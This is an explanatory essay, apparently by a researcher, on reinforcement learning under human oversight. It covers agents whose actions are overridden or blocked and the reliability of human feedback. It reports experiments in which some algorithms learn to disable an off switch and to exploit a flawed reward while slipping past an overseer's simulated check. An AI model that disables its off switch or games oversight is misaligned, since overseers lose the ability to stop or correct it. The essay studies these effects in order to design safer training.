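Suppose the cup robot is in the hall and proposes the stairs, but the overseer sends "go to the kitchen" to the wheels instead. The robot reaches the kitchen and gets a reward of 0. A Q-learner then updates one entry in its table, which is the entry for the stairs if it records its proposal and the entry for the kitchen if it records the action the robot took.

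Let γ be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5. The robot has already learned a value of 1 for being in the kitchen and 0.9 for going there from the hall. Its entry for the stairs is still 0 because it has never driven down them. The update moves the corrected entry halfway towards 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, or halfway towards −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 if the overseer adds a penalty of −1.

| What the robot records | Entry for the stairs | Entry for the kitchen |
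|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, no penalty | rises from 0 to 0.45 | stays at 0.9 |
| Proposed action, with penalty | falls from 0 to −0.05 | stays at 0.9 |
| Executed action, no penalty | stays at 0 | stays at 0.9 |
| Executed action, with penalty | stays at 0 | falls from 0.9 to 0.4 |

A robot that records its proposals without a penalty comes to rate the stairs as highly as the kitchen, because further overrides push the entry for the stairs towards 0.9. It may then take the stairs once the overseer leaves. Penalizing the overridden proposal prevents this. A robot that records executed actions learns nothing false, but it also learns nothing about the stairs. If the penalty is recorded with the executed action, the robot learns to avoid the kitchen, which is the one place it should go.

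*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the agent makes two updates after each override, one with the proposed action and a penalty, and one with the executed action and its real reward.

A strictly agent-agnostic program can't offer this choice, because the function L has no input for the executed action. The agent learns as if the environment had executed the action it proposed.

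### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out what different algorithms learn when they do have that input. They add one function to the Markov decision process (MDP), P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action MDP. In an ordinary MDP, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s). If an overseer always replaces the stairs with the kitchen, P_A is 0 for the stairs, and for the kitchen it is the sum of the policy's probabilities for the two actions.

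P_A depends on the whole policy, so the model also covers an overseer who tests the agent elsewhere or inspects its neural network before letting it act. It covers accidents too, such as a worn motor that no longer carries out some commands.

Researchers define a learning algorithm's objective in several ways. In an ordinary MDP, these definitions all lead to an optimal policy, so researchers can use whichever is most convenient. Langlois and Everitt show that the definitions can lead to different policies when something changes the agent's actions.

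Under reward maximisation, the algorithm looks for the policy that collects the most reward with the overrides in force. Evolution strategies do this by trying variations of a policy, comparing their total rewards and moving towards those that scored well, without using the structure of individual steps. The policies they find take full account of the overseer.

Q-learning is based on the Bellman optimality equation, in which an action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is Q∗ for the task without overrides. An agent that follows this solution acts as if the environment would execute every action it proposes.

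The policy-value condition is behind Sarsa, the relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the next action in place of the maximum:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

When an overseer can override the agent, the "next action" a′ in Sarsa's update is ambiguous. In Virtual Sarsa, a′ is drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not the environment executes it. This version converges to the same values as Q-learning. In Empirical Sarsa, a′ is the action that the environment executes next. Its values account for reward lost to later overrides, but it chooses its current action as if the overseer could not override that action. It may also never converge. Langlois and Everitt construct a task in which an action looks best until the policy is certain to choose it, at which point it looks bad.

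### Why Q-learning can ignore an overseer

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with executed actions converges to Q∗ if the environment executes every action in every state infinitely often. This is because an action such as "go to the kitchen" has the same effect whoever chose it. Overrides change how often the agent updates each entry in its Q-table, but not the value the updates move it towards.

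Strict blocking violates the condition because the robot never takes the stairs and so never corrects that entry. This is harmless if the entry starts at 0. But if the engineers start every entry at 5 to encourage exploration, the entry for the stairs stays at 5 and the robot proposes the stairs on every visit to the hall. The error also spreads. Because the robot values the hall at 5, its value for driving there from the dining room approaches 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of the correct 0.81. The cup still reaches the sink, but only because the overseer keeps sending the robot to the kitchen. R-MAX, which treats anything untried as highly rewarding, would have the same problem if it counted only executed actions.

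Orseau and Armstrong gave an earlier proof in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a warehouse robot that gets 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot gets 0. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that counts the interruptions as part of its task stays indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

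Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa doesn't. A small change to Sarsa's update makes it safely interruptible, and Langlois and Everitt later use the same change in Virtual Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong also extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised learner that can cope with any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

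Their proof for Q-learning also needs every action to occur infinitely often, so interruptions must sometimes fail. In one version of their schedule, an interruption on the nth visit to a state fails with a probability proportional to 1/√n, and the agent explores at random with a probability that shrinks at the same rate. If both constants are 1, the robot has five actions and it picks the stairs only by chance, it drives down them on the nth visit with probability

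1/√n × 1/√n × 1/5 = 1/(5n).

Over 10,000 visits to the hall, this adds up to about two trips down the stairs, and the expected number keeps growing slowly forever. An occasional failed interruption just gets the warehouse robot wet, but the schedule is useless when the action is catastrophic. Orseau and Armstrong also build the interruption into the agent's own choice of actions, so their method isn't agent-agnostic.

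### What four algorithms learned

Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning, both forms of Sarsa and an evolution strategy on a small oversight task. The agent chooses whether to do a job for real or in a simulation, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. Doing the job properly earns 2 points for real and 0 in the simulation. The reward function has a flaw, and exploiting it earns one point more than doing the job properly in either place. When the agent is about to act for real, an overseer first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real job and the agent receives a reward of −3.

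Each algorithm went through 100 training runs of ten million steps, and all 100 ended in the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Choice | Does the overseer abort the real job? | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real job | Yes | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real job | Yes | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Yes, if it ends up there by accident | 0.6 |
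| Evolution strategy | Real job | No | 2.7 |

An honest agent that always did the job properly would average 1.8. Q-learning started with the honest policy because of how the program broke ties between equal entries, but its average fell to −2.6 during training. Random exploration made this possible. In about one check in fifteen, the simulated agent happened to pick an action other than the exploit, so the overseer let the real agent's exploit through. The Q-learner then learned that the exploit gives a reward of 3, but its update never accounted for how rarely the exploit gets through.

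The evolution strategy needed far more training data, but it found the policy with the highest possible reward, and that policy avoids the override. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their very low scores, because the overseer can learn from their constant attempts that the reward function has a flaw. This seems right to me as far as the overseer's interests go, but only if someone looks at the attempts and fixes the reward.

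The other two tasks are gridworlds that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. In one, the agent walks to a goal past a spot where an overseer has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode, unless it has first pressed a button that disables the off switch. In the other, there is a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace 90% of the agent's actions. A designer would want the agent to avoid both the button and the whisky.

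| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what the designer would want in both tasks. Each algorithm either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them, and it can't tell whether an overseer or the whisky caused them. The result for Virtual Sarsa in the off-switch task is less firm than it appears in the table, because individual runs switched back and forth between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in that task.

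Leike and colleagues had seen the same contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa, and suspected that it arose because Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise presents off-policy algorithms as good candidates for safe interruptibility. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still behaves like Q-learning. The difference depends on whether the overseer's changes affect the values that the algorithm is designed to learn.

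Policy-gradient methods, which include most of the learners in the experiments on blocking, fit neither group. Langlois and Everitt tested a basic one, REINFORCE, on a choice between three options worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment favoured whichever options the policy made least likely. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, compared with 0.55 for the evolution strategy and −0.46 for Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa. Choosing all three options equally often would have averaged 0. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

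### What this means for an agent-agnostic program

Designers can get a Q-learner to avoid the whisky by letting it record the actions it proposes. The random moves then look like part of the world, which Q-learning takes into account. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it doesn't work with an overseer who tests the policy in other states.

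An agent behind a protocol program always records its proposals, so the same reasoning applies to the overseer. A Q-learner in this position would treat the off switch as part of the grid and could learn that disabling it increases its reward. To ignore overrides, it would need information that the function L can't receive.

If the overseer's decisions depend only on the state and the proposed action, the house and the overseer together form one ordinary MDP, and every algorithm that solves it perfectly finds an equally good policy. That policy may avoid places where the overseer steps in. The overseer wants this near a staircase, but in the warehouse it means the agent doesn't fetch the boxes from outside.

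### Agents that clip their rewards

Real agents also differ in how they process rewards. The Double DQN agent that Saunders and colleagues used in Space Invaders clipped its rewards to +1 or −1, so a penalty of −200 counted the same as a penalty of −1.

This matters most when the overseer only penalises an action and doesn't block it. If shooting a hole through a barrier soon let the agent hit two more invaders, it would gain about 2 in reward and lose 1. Saunders and colleagues mention this as a possible strategy, though their agent did not appear to use it. In Pong and Road Runner, they could rule out such trade-offs by making the penalty larger than the best score their agents achieved, by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner. The Road Runner agent divided all its rewards by 100, but this kept the penalty just as large relative to the other rewards.

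If the overseer also blocks the action, a penalty of −1 is usually enough. The agent gains nothing from a blocked attempt, so the condition r_bad < (1 − γ)V(s) fails only if the agent can expect to lose a point at every step from then on. This fits the experiments, in which a Double DQN agent with clipped rewards mastered Pong under the Blocker with no catastrophes.

Clipping can also undo the guarantee for potential-based shaping. In the earlier example, the goal is three steps away and worth 5, and a slide leads from the last square before it back to the start. If the potential is −10 times the distance to the goal and γ = 0.95, the two steps forwards add 11 and 10.5 and the slide subtracts 18.5, so going round in circles has no advantage. After clipping, the agent receives 1, 1 and −1. Endless laps are now worth about 7.3, while walking to the goal is worth only about 2.9, because clipping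 also reduces the reward there to 1. The shaping now encourages looping, just as the bonus it was supposed to replace did, and this can't be seen from outside the agent.

Saunders and colleagues suggest changing the learner to handle rewards of very different sizes, but warn that extreme outliers will sometimes be hard for deep reinforcement learning. Either way, someone has to know how the agent uses its rewards.

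### Tests with deep learning agents

Krasowski and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They trained agents with four deep learning algorithms, one of them in two versions, to balance a pendulum and to keep a simulated quadrotor steady under random disturbances, with ten random seeds for each. A safety check based on a model of the system determined which actions were safe. They compared three ways of enforcing this check: replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one, projecting it onto the nearest safe one, and masking, which lets the agent choose only from safe actions.

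All three methods prevented every violation. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest reward on average across the algorithms. Projection sends every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the agent tries actions there disproportionately often, and a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave it with very little room for its next move.

The way agents recorded an override also affected how well they learned. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. Recording the executed action helped with projection but made agents worse with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a replacement usually lies further from the proposal, so the agent's own policy would have been unlikely to choose it. The effect was prominent in PPO, an on-policy method. They recommend using the penalty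 wherever possible and recording executed actions only for off-policy learners.

This helps agent-agnostic training, since a protocol program can send a penalty to any agent but can't report which action was executed. A constant penalty was enough to improve results, although Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning.

In 2025, Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of using projection. Some agents treated the filter as part of the environment, as a protocol program does, and others had it built into their policy. A built-in filter lets the learning signal pass back through the correction, but action aliasing reduces that signal to zero in the direction of the correction. An agent with an external filter has to learn about the aliasing from experience, and its value estimates only approximate it. In the experiments, aliasing harmed the agents with built-in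 filters more. With suitable remedies, such as a penalty for the distance between the proposed and executed actions, these agents could match or beat improved agents with external filters.

Both comparisons used computed safety checks instead of a human overseer. The environment also advanced after every correction, so the comparisons don't cover the original form of blocking, in which the environment does not advance.

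## How do people actually give feedback?

The agent-agnostic framework allows the human to behave in almost any way. Abel and colleagues let the function H, which represents the human, have memory and involve chance, so it could describe somebody who gets tired, changes their mind or presses the wrong button. But their blocking program and reward-shaping formula make sense only if the person would judge the same action in the same situation the same way over time. The program uses a fixed set of forbidden state-action pairs, and the formula adds a fixed amount for each state.

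Later systems often rely on the same assumption. In *GUIDE* (2024), people rate an agent in real time while a neural network learns to predict their ratings from the state and action alone, so it can keep rating after they leave. But *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examines the ratings of 50 people in three games and reports that near-identical moments within the same run received very different ratings. The agent's skill can hardly have changed much within one run, so delayed or inconsistent feedback seems the more likely cause. Over longer periods of training, the agent's skill also affects people's ratings.

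### The same step, praised and scolded

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Participants learned beforehand whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of all three. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to treats.

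The dog didn't learn anything. It walked the course three times, and its behaviour in the first two rounds depended on the participant's group. A bad dog went straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all participants rated the same first step of that round, and the groups differed only in what they had seen before.

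| The dog's first two rounds | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the step, while the others tended to scold it. The first group's ratings differed clearly from those of each of the other two groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ from each other. It is less certain that the first group favored praise, because the ratings varied a lot and some participants punished the improved dog.

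MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, and they model it with the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where both values assume that the agent keeps following its current policy. The advantage is the amount by which an action beats what the agent usually does. Suppose the step through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 2 and the shortest route 6. The detour then has an advantage of 2 for a dog that always walks through the green, 0 for a dog that always takes the detour and −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest route.

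The advantage function fits the first and last groups. But it also predicts indifference towards the dog that took the detour three times in a row, and participants rated that dog clearly negatively. They may have lost patience because it had ignored two rounds of their feedback, or judged it against the instructions, which asked for the fastest permitted route. So the advantage function describes people better than a fixed reward does, but not completely. In the 2026 survey, Bahrpeyma still treats policy-dependent feedback as mathematically distinct from a reward.

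### When the praise runs out

Now suppose that a dog does learn, by predicting the trainer's rating for each route and taking the one with the highest prediction. Its predictions start at 0, and its learning rate is 0.5. It tries the detour, and the trainer, relieved that it avoided the green squares, rates the route 2, so its prediction for the detour rises to 1. Then it tries the shortest route and gets a 4, so its prediction for that route rises to 2.

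As the dog keeps taking the shortest route, the trainer gets used to it and gives a rating of 1, then 0. The prediction for the shortest route falls to 1.5 and then to 0.75, which is below the 1 for the detour, so the dog goes back to the detour even though the trainer hasn't changed their mind about either route. A scolding of −4 would lower the prediction for the detour to −1.5 and send the dog back to the shortest route, but the trainer would have to keep supervising behavior the dog had already learned.

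MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same effect on a real robot running TAMER, the method in which an agent predicts a person's ratings. The trainer first gave many quick rewards for standing still in front of a ball, then rewarded the robot for driving forwards when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stood still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove off. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted rating for standing still below the one for driving.

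The trainer's silence is a further problem for an agent behind a protocol program. The function L takes a reward at every step, so the program has to turn silence into a number, most naturally 0. COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm for learning from policy-dependent feedback, leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer does nothing.

### Late by half a second

MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and a person's reaction at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so a rating could arrive 6 to 24 actions late. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) reports a measured delay of about 0.66 seconds, or 20 steps, when people controlled a robot with muscle signals. People also gave less feedback when they had to steer the robot and judge it at the same time.

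No single correction for feedback delay suits everyone. MacGlashan and colleagues assumed a delay of 0.2 seconds for their trainer, whereas *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that just over a second worked for its task and trainers. The delay also varies from one reaction to the next. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an experiment in which a small change in the assumed distribution of delays greatly affected performance.

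People need more time if they have to judge every action. In the experiments for *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), participants labelled each move in a game that gave them 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds per move. Most thought they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds, or longer, to label everything correctly. Of those who had 1.5 seconds, 64% expected to make more mistakes with 1 second, and 69% expected more mental strain. These are participants' own estimates, but they suggest that the 0.8 seconds per step in the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues was fast, even for researchers who knew exactly what to look for.

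### Judging an action or naming one

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of advice. Evaluative advice judges the action the agent has just taken, while informative advice names the action it should take next. A late judgement does more harm than a late suggestion, which may explain the paper's results. Naming the best of eight possible actions also conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, compared with one bit for a yes or no, but it requires the person to know the right action rather than just recognise a wrong one.

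Bignold and colleagues recruited 20 university students without experience in machine learning. The task was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. The students heard in advance that the solution was to drive as far up one side as possible, then turn round and accelerate the other way. Ten of them could approve or disapprove of the car's last action, which raised or lowered its reward by 1. The other ten could tell the car to accelerate left or right, and it did so. Everybody had about half a second per step and could stop whenever they liked.

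The students who named actions were almost twice as accurate as those who judged actions. They also gave advice on more than twice as many steps, which Bignold and colleagues interpreted as willingness to help for longer. But in the questionnaire, the two groups were about equally content with the time they had spent.

The difference in accuracy is very large for such a small study and would be significant under any reasonable test. The evidence for the other differences is weaker. Bignold and colleagues counted any p-value up to 0.1146 as significant, which is exactly the p-value of the weakest result they accepted. With the usual limit of 0.05, the difference in the number of steps is still significant (p = 0.037), but the difference in the share of opportunities that people used is not (p = 0.11).

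Bignold and colleagues suspect that late responses caused much of the gap in accuracy. In Mountain Car, the best action usually stays the same for many steps, so "left" is still good advice one step later. An untrained car, however, picks its actions largely at random. If it accelerates right and then left, a "wrong" that the student meant for the first action is applied to the second. The errors fit this explanation, because the students who named actions made most of their mistakes in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. If so, the result may not carry over to tasks where the best action changes at every step, or where people have more than half a second to respond.

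### Asking people or waiting for them

The next choice is whether the agent asks for feedback or the person volunteers it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that requested feedback is quicker and easier to give, because a person who volunteers feedback must also keep looking for chances to give it. Coroiu and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, compared the two in virtual reality.

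In one study, participants stood in a simulated workshop and sorted objects from crates by colour. A humanoid robot brought and removed the crates, crossing the paths of two other robots. Participants answered one question with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down: "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" One group of 21 had to answer after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Another group of 23 could open the question whenever they wanted. Afterwards, everybody filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

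| | Prompted | At will |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |

Prompting people produced more feedback than letting them give it at will, and neither reported mental load nor time spent on each answer differed credibly between the groups. But at-will feedback matched participants' sense of safety better. In a statistical model, the link between feedback and sense of safety was stronger in the at-will group by 1.0, with a 95% credible interval of 0.13 to 1.9 (under the model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in this range). At-will feedback may also have tracked the robot's closeness to the participant slightly better, though the interval for that difference just includes zero.

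Coroiu and colleagues point out two weaknesses in their prompts. The question appeared right after the robot finished a delivery, which may have made people more likely to approve. And because every robot stopped automatically within a metre of anyone else, the distance was always technically "sufficient", even when it felt too small. A prompt without these flaws might have worked better. The study also excluded four people who gave no feedback. If they could have given it whenever they wanted, their silence is evidence against that method.

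The robots didn't learn from the answers. They followed the game engine's built-in navigation throughout, so the study measures how well feedback reflects what people feel, not how well a robot trained on that feedback would perform.

### Kind teachers who go quiet

Both of Coroiu's groups approved far more often than they disapproved, as people usually do. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal observed untrained people teaching a simulated robot through its reward signal. The teachers favoured positive feedback. They also used rewards to guide the robot's next action, although its algorithm could only treat a reward as feedback on what it had just done.

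A good agent deserves praise, so a high share of praise doesn't prove a bias. In Bignold's study, 66% of the judgements were positive, and Bignold and colleagues treat anything above 50% as a sign of bias. That threshold would be right only if half of the car's actions had been wrong. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) recounts stronger evidence from a Tetris experiment by Knox and Stone, in which 17% of the participants kept praising an agent that played terribly.

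People also give less feedback as training goes on. Fatigue may be one cause, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that policy-dependent feedback would also fade, because there is less and less improvement to praise. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) found that trainers can increase their feedback again. They had students train Tetris agents, one version of which was designed to play worse whenever its trainer's feedback became rarer. Its trainers gave more feedback overall. Tired trainers might have ignored the bad moves, so at least part of the decline seems to come from having nothing to criticize. It remained unclear whether the extra feedback produced agents that played better.

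In another experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 students that they were teaching an agent and 30 others that they were only criticising a recording. What the students were told made little difference to how often they gave feedback or how well the agents played, although the researchers had expected it to matter.

### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people notice when an agent has become worse. The 280 online participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava, and marked each move they would have made differently. The system then replaced the agent's policy with whichever of several ready-made alternatives agreed best with all the corrections so far. This happened five times. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse.

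One group received each new policy automatically, and 65% of these updates improved the agent's average score over 18 different boards. The other groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the board where they had just given feedback, some on a random board and some on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When an update had not helped, participants who saw the same board again picked the better policy 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who saw the board with the largest difference were right 72.7% of the time. The system had chosen each new policy for its agreement with the person's corrections, so the policy was likely to look good on the board where the person had made them. Yet people who saw that board were more convinced that the demonstration had shown how their feedback changed the agent.

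Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they knew the exact scoring rule. Engineers who train an agent from human feedback often lack such a rule and would have to look for boards where the two policies behave differently. The agent also switched between finished policies instead of learning gradually, which probably made the changes easier to see.

### What a program can change from outside

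A protocol program decides when to call H and what to ask, so it can deal with several of these problems without any knowledge of the agent. The simplest remedy for delay is to pause at every step to give the person time to respond, as in a system Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe. The pause doesn't affect L, which acts only when the program calls it. This works in a simulator or a board game, but in a real house the cup robot keeps rolling. The program can't attach a late rating to the right step, because L receives each reward together with the current state.

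A reward model inside the program can get around this. The program can record recent steps, match each rating to what happened half a second earlier and train the model on the matched pairs. The agent then gets its rewards from the model without delay. The program still has to estimate each person's delay, perhaps with a short reaction test beforehand. It can also exclude steps without feedback from the model's training instead of counting them as zeros.

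That doesn't help when the trainer's praise gets weaker. Asking people to compare two clips, as Christiano and colleagues did, should help more, since someone used to good behaviour can still say which clip is better. The program could also mix clips from early and late in training so that people don't judge them against the agent's latest behaviour. People criticise a recording much as they teach a live agent, which suggests that little would be lost by using clips, though this result comes from one game and one group of students.

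If people are better at naming actions, a program can also use that by blocking every other action until the agent proposes the named one. The agent then gets credit for an action it actually took. This only works if the environment can wait, and if the person names the wrong action, the program will block the right one.

For the workshop robot, a program could keep the button so that people can give feedback whenever they want, and also ask them questions at times when the robot hasn't just finished a delivery. The questions could be worded so that "too close for comfort" is a possible answer. There should be only a few of them, because Bignold and colleagues cite earlier work in which a stream of questions from the agent led some teachers to "turn their brain off".

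Getting people to give more feedback is harder from outside the agent. When the person goes quiet, the protocol program could imitate the Tetris agent by replacing good actions with bad ones, but the agent would then attribute the bad results to the good actions it had proposed. This would also be unsafe where a bad action could cause harm, such as near a staircase. Li, Hung and colleagues tried to get trainers more involved through the design of the screen, for example by displaying information about the agent. A protocol program can display only what passes through it, such as the score, so it can't show how confident the agent is in its next action.

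The program can also record the agent in a set of simulated test situations, repeat the tests later and show the person the pair of recordings that differ most. Running the tests may change the agent, since L may learn from every call. If the person prefers the earlier version, the program can't restore it, because L has no input for undoing what it has learned.

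## How does the quality of feedback change what the agent learns?

Feedback can be poor in several ways, and they don't all harm the agent equally. Experiments usually vary one or two of the following:

- correctness: how often a judgement is right
- frequency: how often the person gives any feedback at all
- timing: how long after the action it arrives, and at what stage of training
- coverage: which situations it deals with
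- agreement: whether other people would judge the same action the same way.

Someone who watches the cup robot in the hall but never follows it into the kitchen may give correct feedback every time and still leave part of the task without any.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Random errors vary from one judgement to the next, like pressing the wrong button. If a person judges the same action several times, the right answers gradually outnumber the wrong ones. With three labels that are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is right with probability

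0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

Less accurate labels need many more repetitions.

| Each label is wrong | Labels needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 3 |
| 30% of the time | 17 |
| 40% of the time | 65 |

If labels are wrong half the time, no number is enough. Beyond that, extra labels make the majority less reliable.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a systematic error recurs whenever the same situation comes up. If everyone who watches the cup robot mistakes a steep ramp for a good shortcut, a thousand labels will repeat the same mistake. The bad adviser in the PIES experiments also made a systematic error, because it rewarded every move away from the goal.

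Two people with the same average accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Suppose each repeatedly judges the same ten situations and is right 70% of the time. The first person's errors are random across all ten, while the second is always wrong about the same three. After 17 rounds, the first person's majority verdict is right about 96% of the time, but the second person's is still right in only seven of the ten situations.

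Checking whether people repeat their answers doesn't help either. The first person gives the same answer twice only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while the second always does, so the second seems more dependable even though repetition can't remove that person's mistakes. Removing them requires reviewing the labels, as Saunders and colleagues did for Road Runner, or asking someone else who doesn't make the same mistakes.

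### A simulated teacher who is sometimes wrong

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues varied the correctness and frequency of feedback separately. Their teacher was a program that labelled the agent's last action "right" or "wrong". It gave a label with probability L at each step, and each label was correct with probability C. They call C the consistency of the feedback, but *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) uses "inconsistent" for feedback that comes only some of the time.

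Most earlier methods turned "right" into a reward of, say, +1 and "wrong" into −1. Griffith and colleagues instead treated each label as evidence about which action is best. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones. Then the probability that the action is good is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, a lead of one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, a lead of two gives 0.94 and a lead of three gives 0.985. With C = 0.55, the probability exceeds 0.95 only once the lead reaches 15. For a good action, the lead grows by only 0.1 per label on average, so passing 0.95 takes around 150 labels, compared with about five when C = 0.8. With C = 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 regardless of the labels.

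If only one action in each state is best, labels for the other actions are evidence as well. Griffith and colleagues then weight action a by

C^Δₐ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

Suppose the cup robot is in the hall and C is 0.8. The kitchen has two "right" labels, turning back has one "wrong" label and the stairs have none. The weights are 3.2, 0.05 and 0.2, which give probabilities of 93%, 1% and 6%.

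The agent multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If its own experience favoured the stairs at 50%, turning back at 30% and the kitchen at 20%, the combined probabilities would be 13%, 2% and 85%. The labels count for more as they accumulate, and so does the agent's experience. This method, which Griffith and colleagues call Advise, needs the agent's own probabilities, so a protocol program can't use it on an unknown learner.

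They compared Advise with three methods that turn labels into rewards:

- Reward shaping adds the human's reward to the task reward.
- Action biasing adds it to the Q-values, but only when the agent chooses an action.
- Control sharing sometimes lets the agent take the action with the best feedback and otherwise leaves the choice to the learner.

The underlying learner was always Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. The games were small versions of Pac-Man, on a 5-by-5 grid with one ghost, and Frogger, on a 4-by-4 grid with two cars. Each result averages 500 runs of 300 episodes. In the table for Pac-Man, a score of 0 means the agent did no better than the learner without a teacher, and 1 is the highest possible score.

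| Method | Label every step, always correct | Label every step, 55% correct | Label on 10% of steps, always correct | Label on 50% of steps, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | −0.33 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | −0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | −2.87 | 0.01 | −0.18 |

(The paper's own table swaps the settings of the two middle columns. The ones here follow its text and graphs.)

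A teacher who gave feedback on only 10% of steps but was always right was far more useful than one who gave feedback on every step but was right only 55% of the time. A plausible reason is that the first teacher provides more information. A label that is correct with probability C carries 1 + C log₂ C + (1 − C) log₂(1 − C) bits, which is 1 bit for a perfect teacher, 0.28 bits at 80% accuracy and only 0.007 bits at 55%. The first teacher therefore provides an average of 0.1 bits per step, about 14 times as much as the second.

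With the unreliable teacher, Advise did about as well as learning without a teacher, while the other methods did worse. In Frogger, Advise had the highest score in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where 55% of the labels were correct, action biasing scored slightly higher, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

The comparison favours Advise, though, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C but tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout. They tested how much this matters by changing the size of the reward in action biasing. In Pac-Man, a reward of 1,000 per label beat the unadvised learner when labels came on half the steps and were 80% correct. With 55% correct labels, the same reward made learning far worse, and the best setting was 0, which means ignoring the teacher. So some of the harm came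 from giving poor feedback too much weight. With reward shaping, the added rewards also sometimes sent the agent into endless loops.

The settings also depend on the size of the task. In a 6-by-6 Frogger with four cars and 33,360 labelled states, Advise still helped, but the other three methods had almost no effect. They phase out the teacher's influence at a fixed rate, which was too fast for a task that takes 50,000 episodes to learn.

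### When the agent misjudges its teacher

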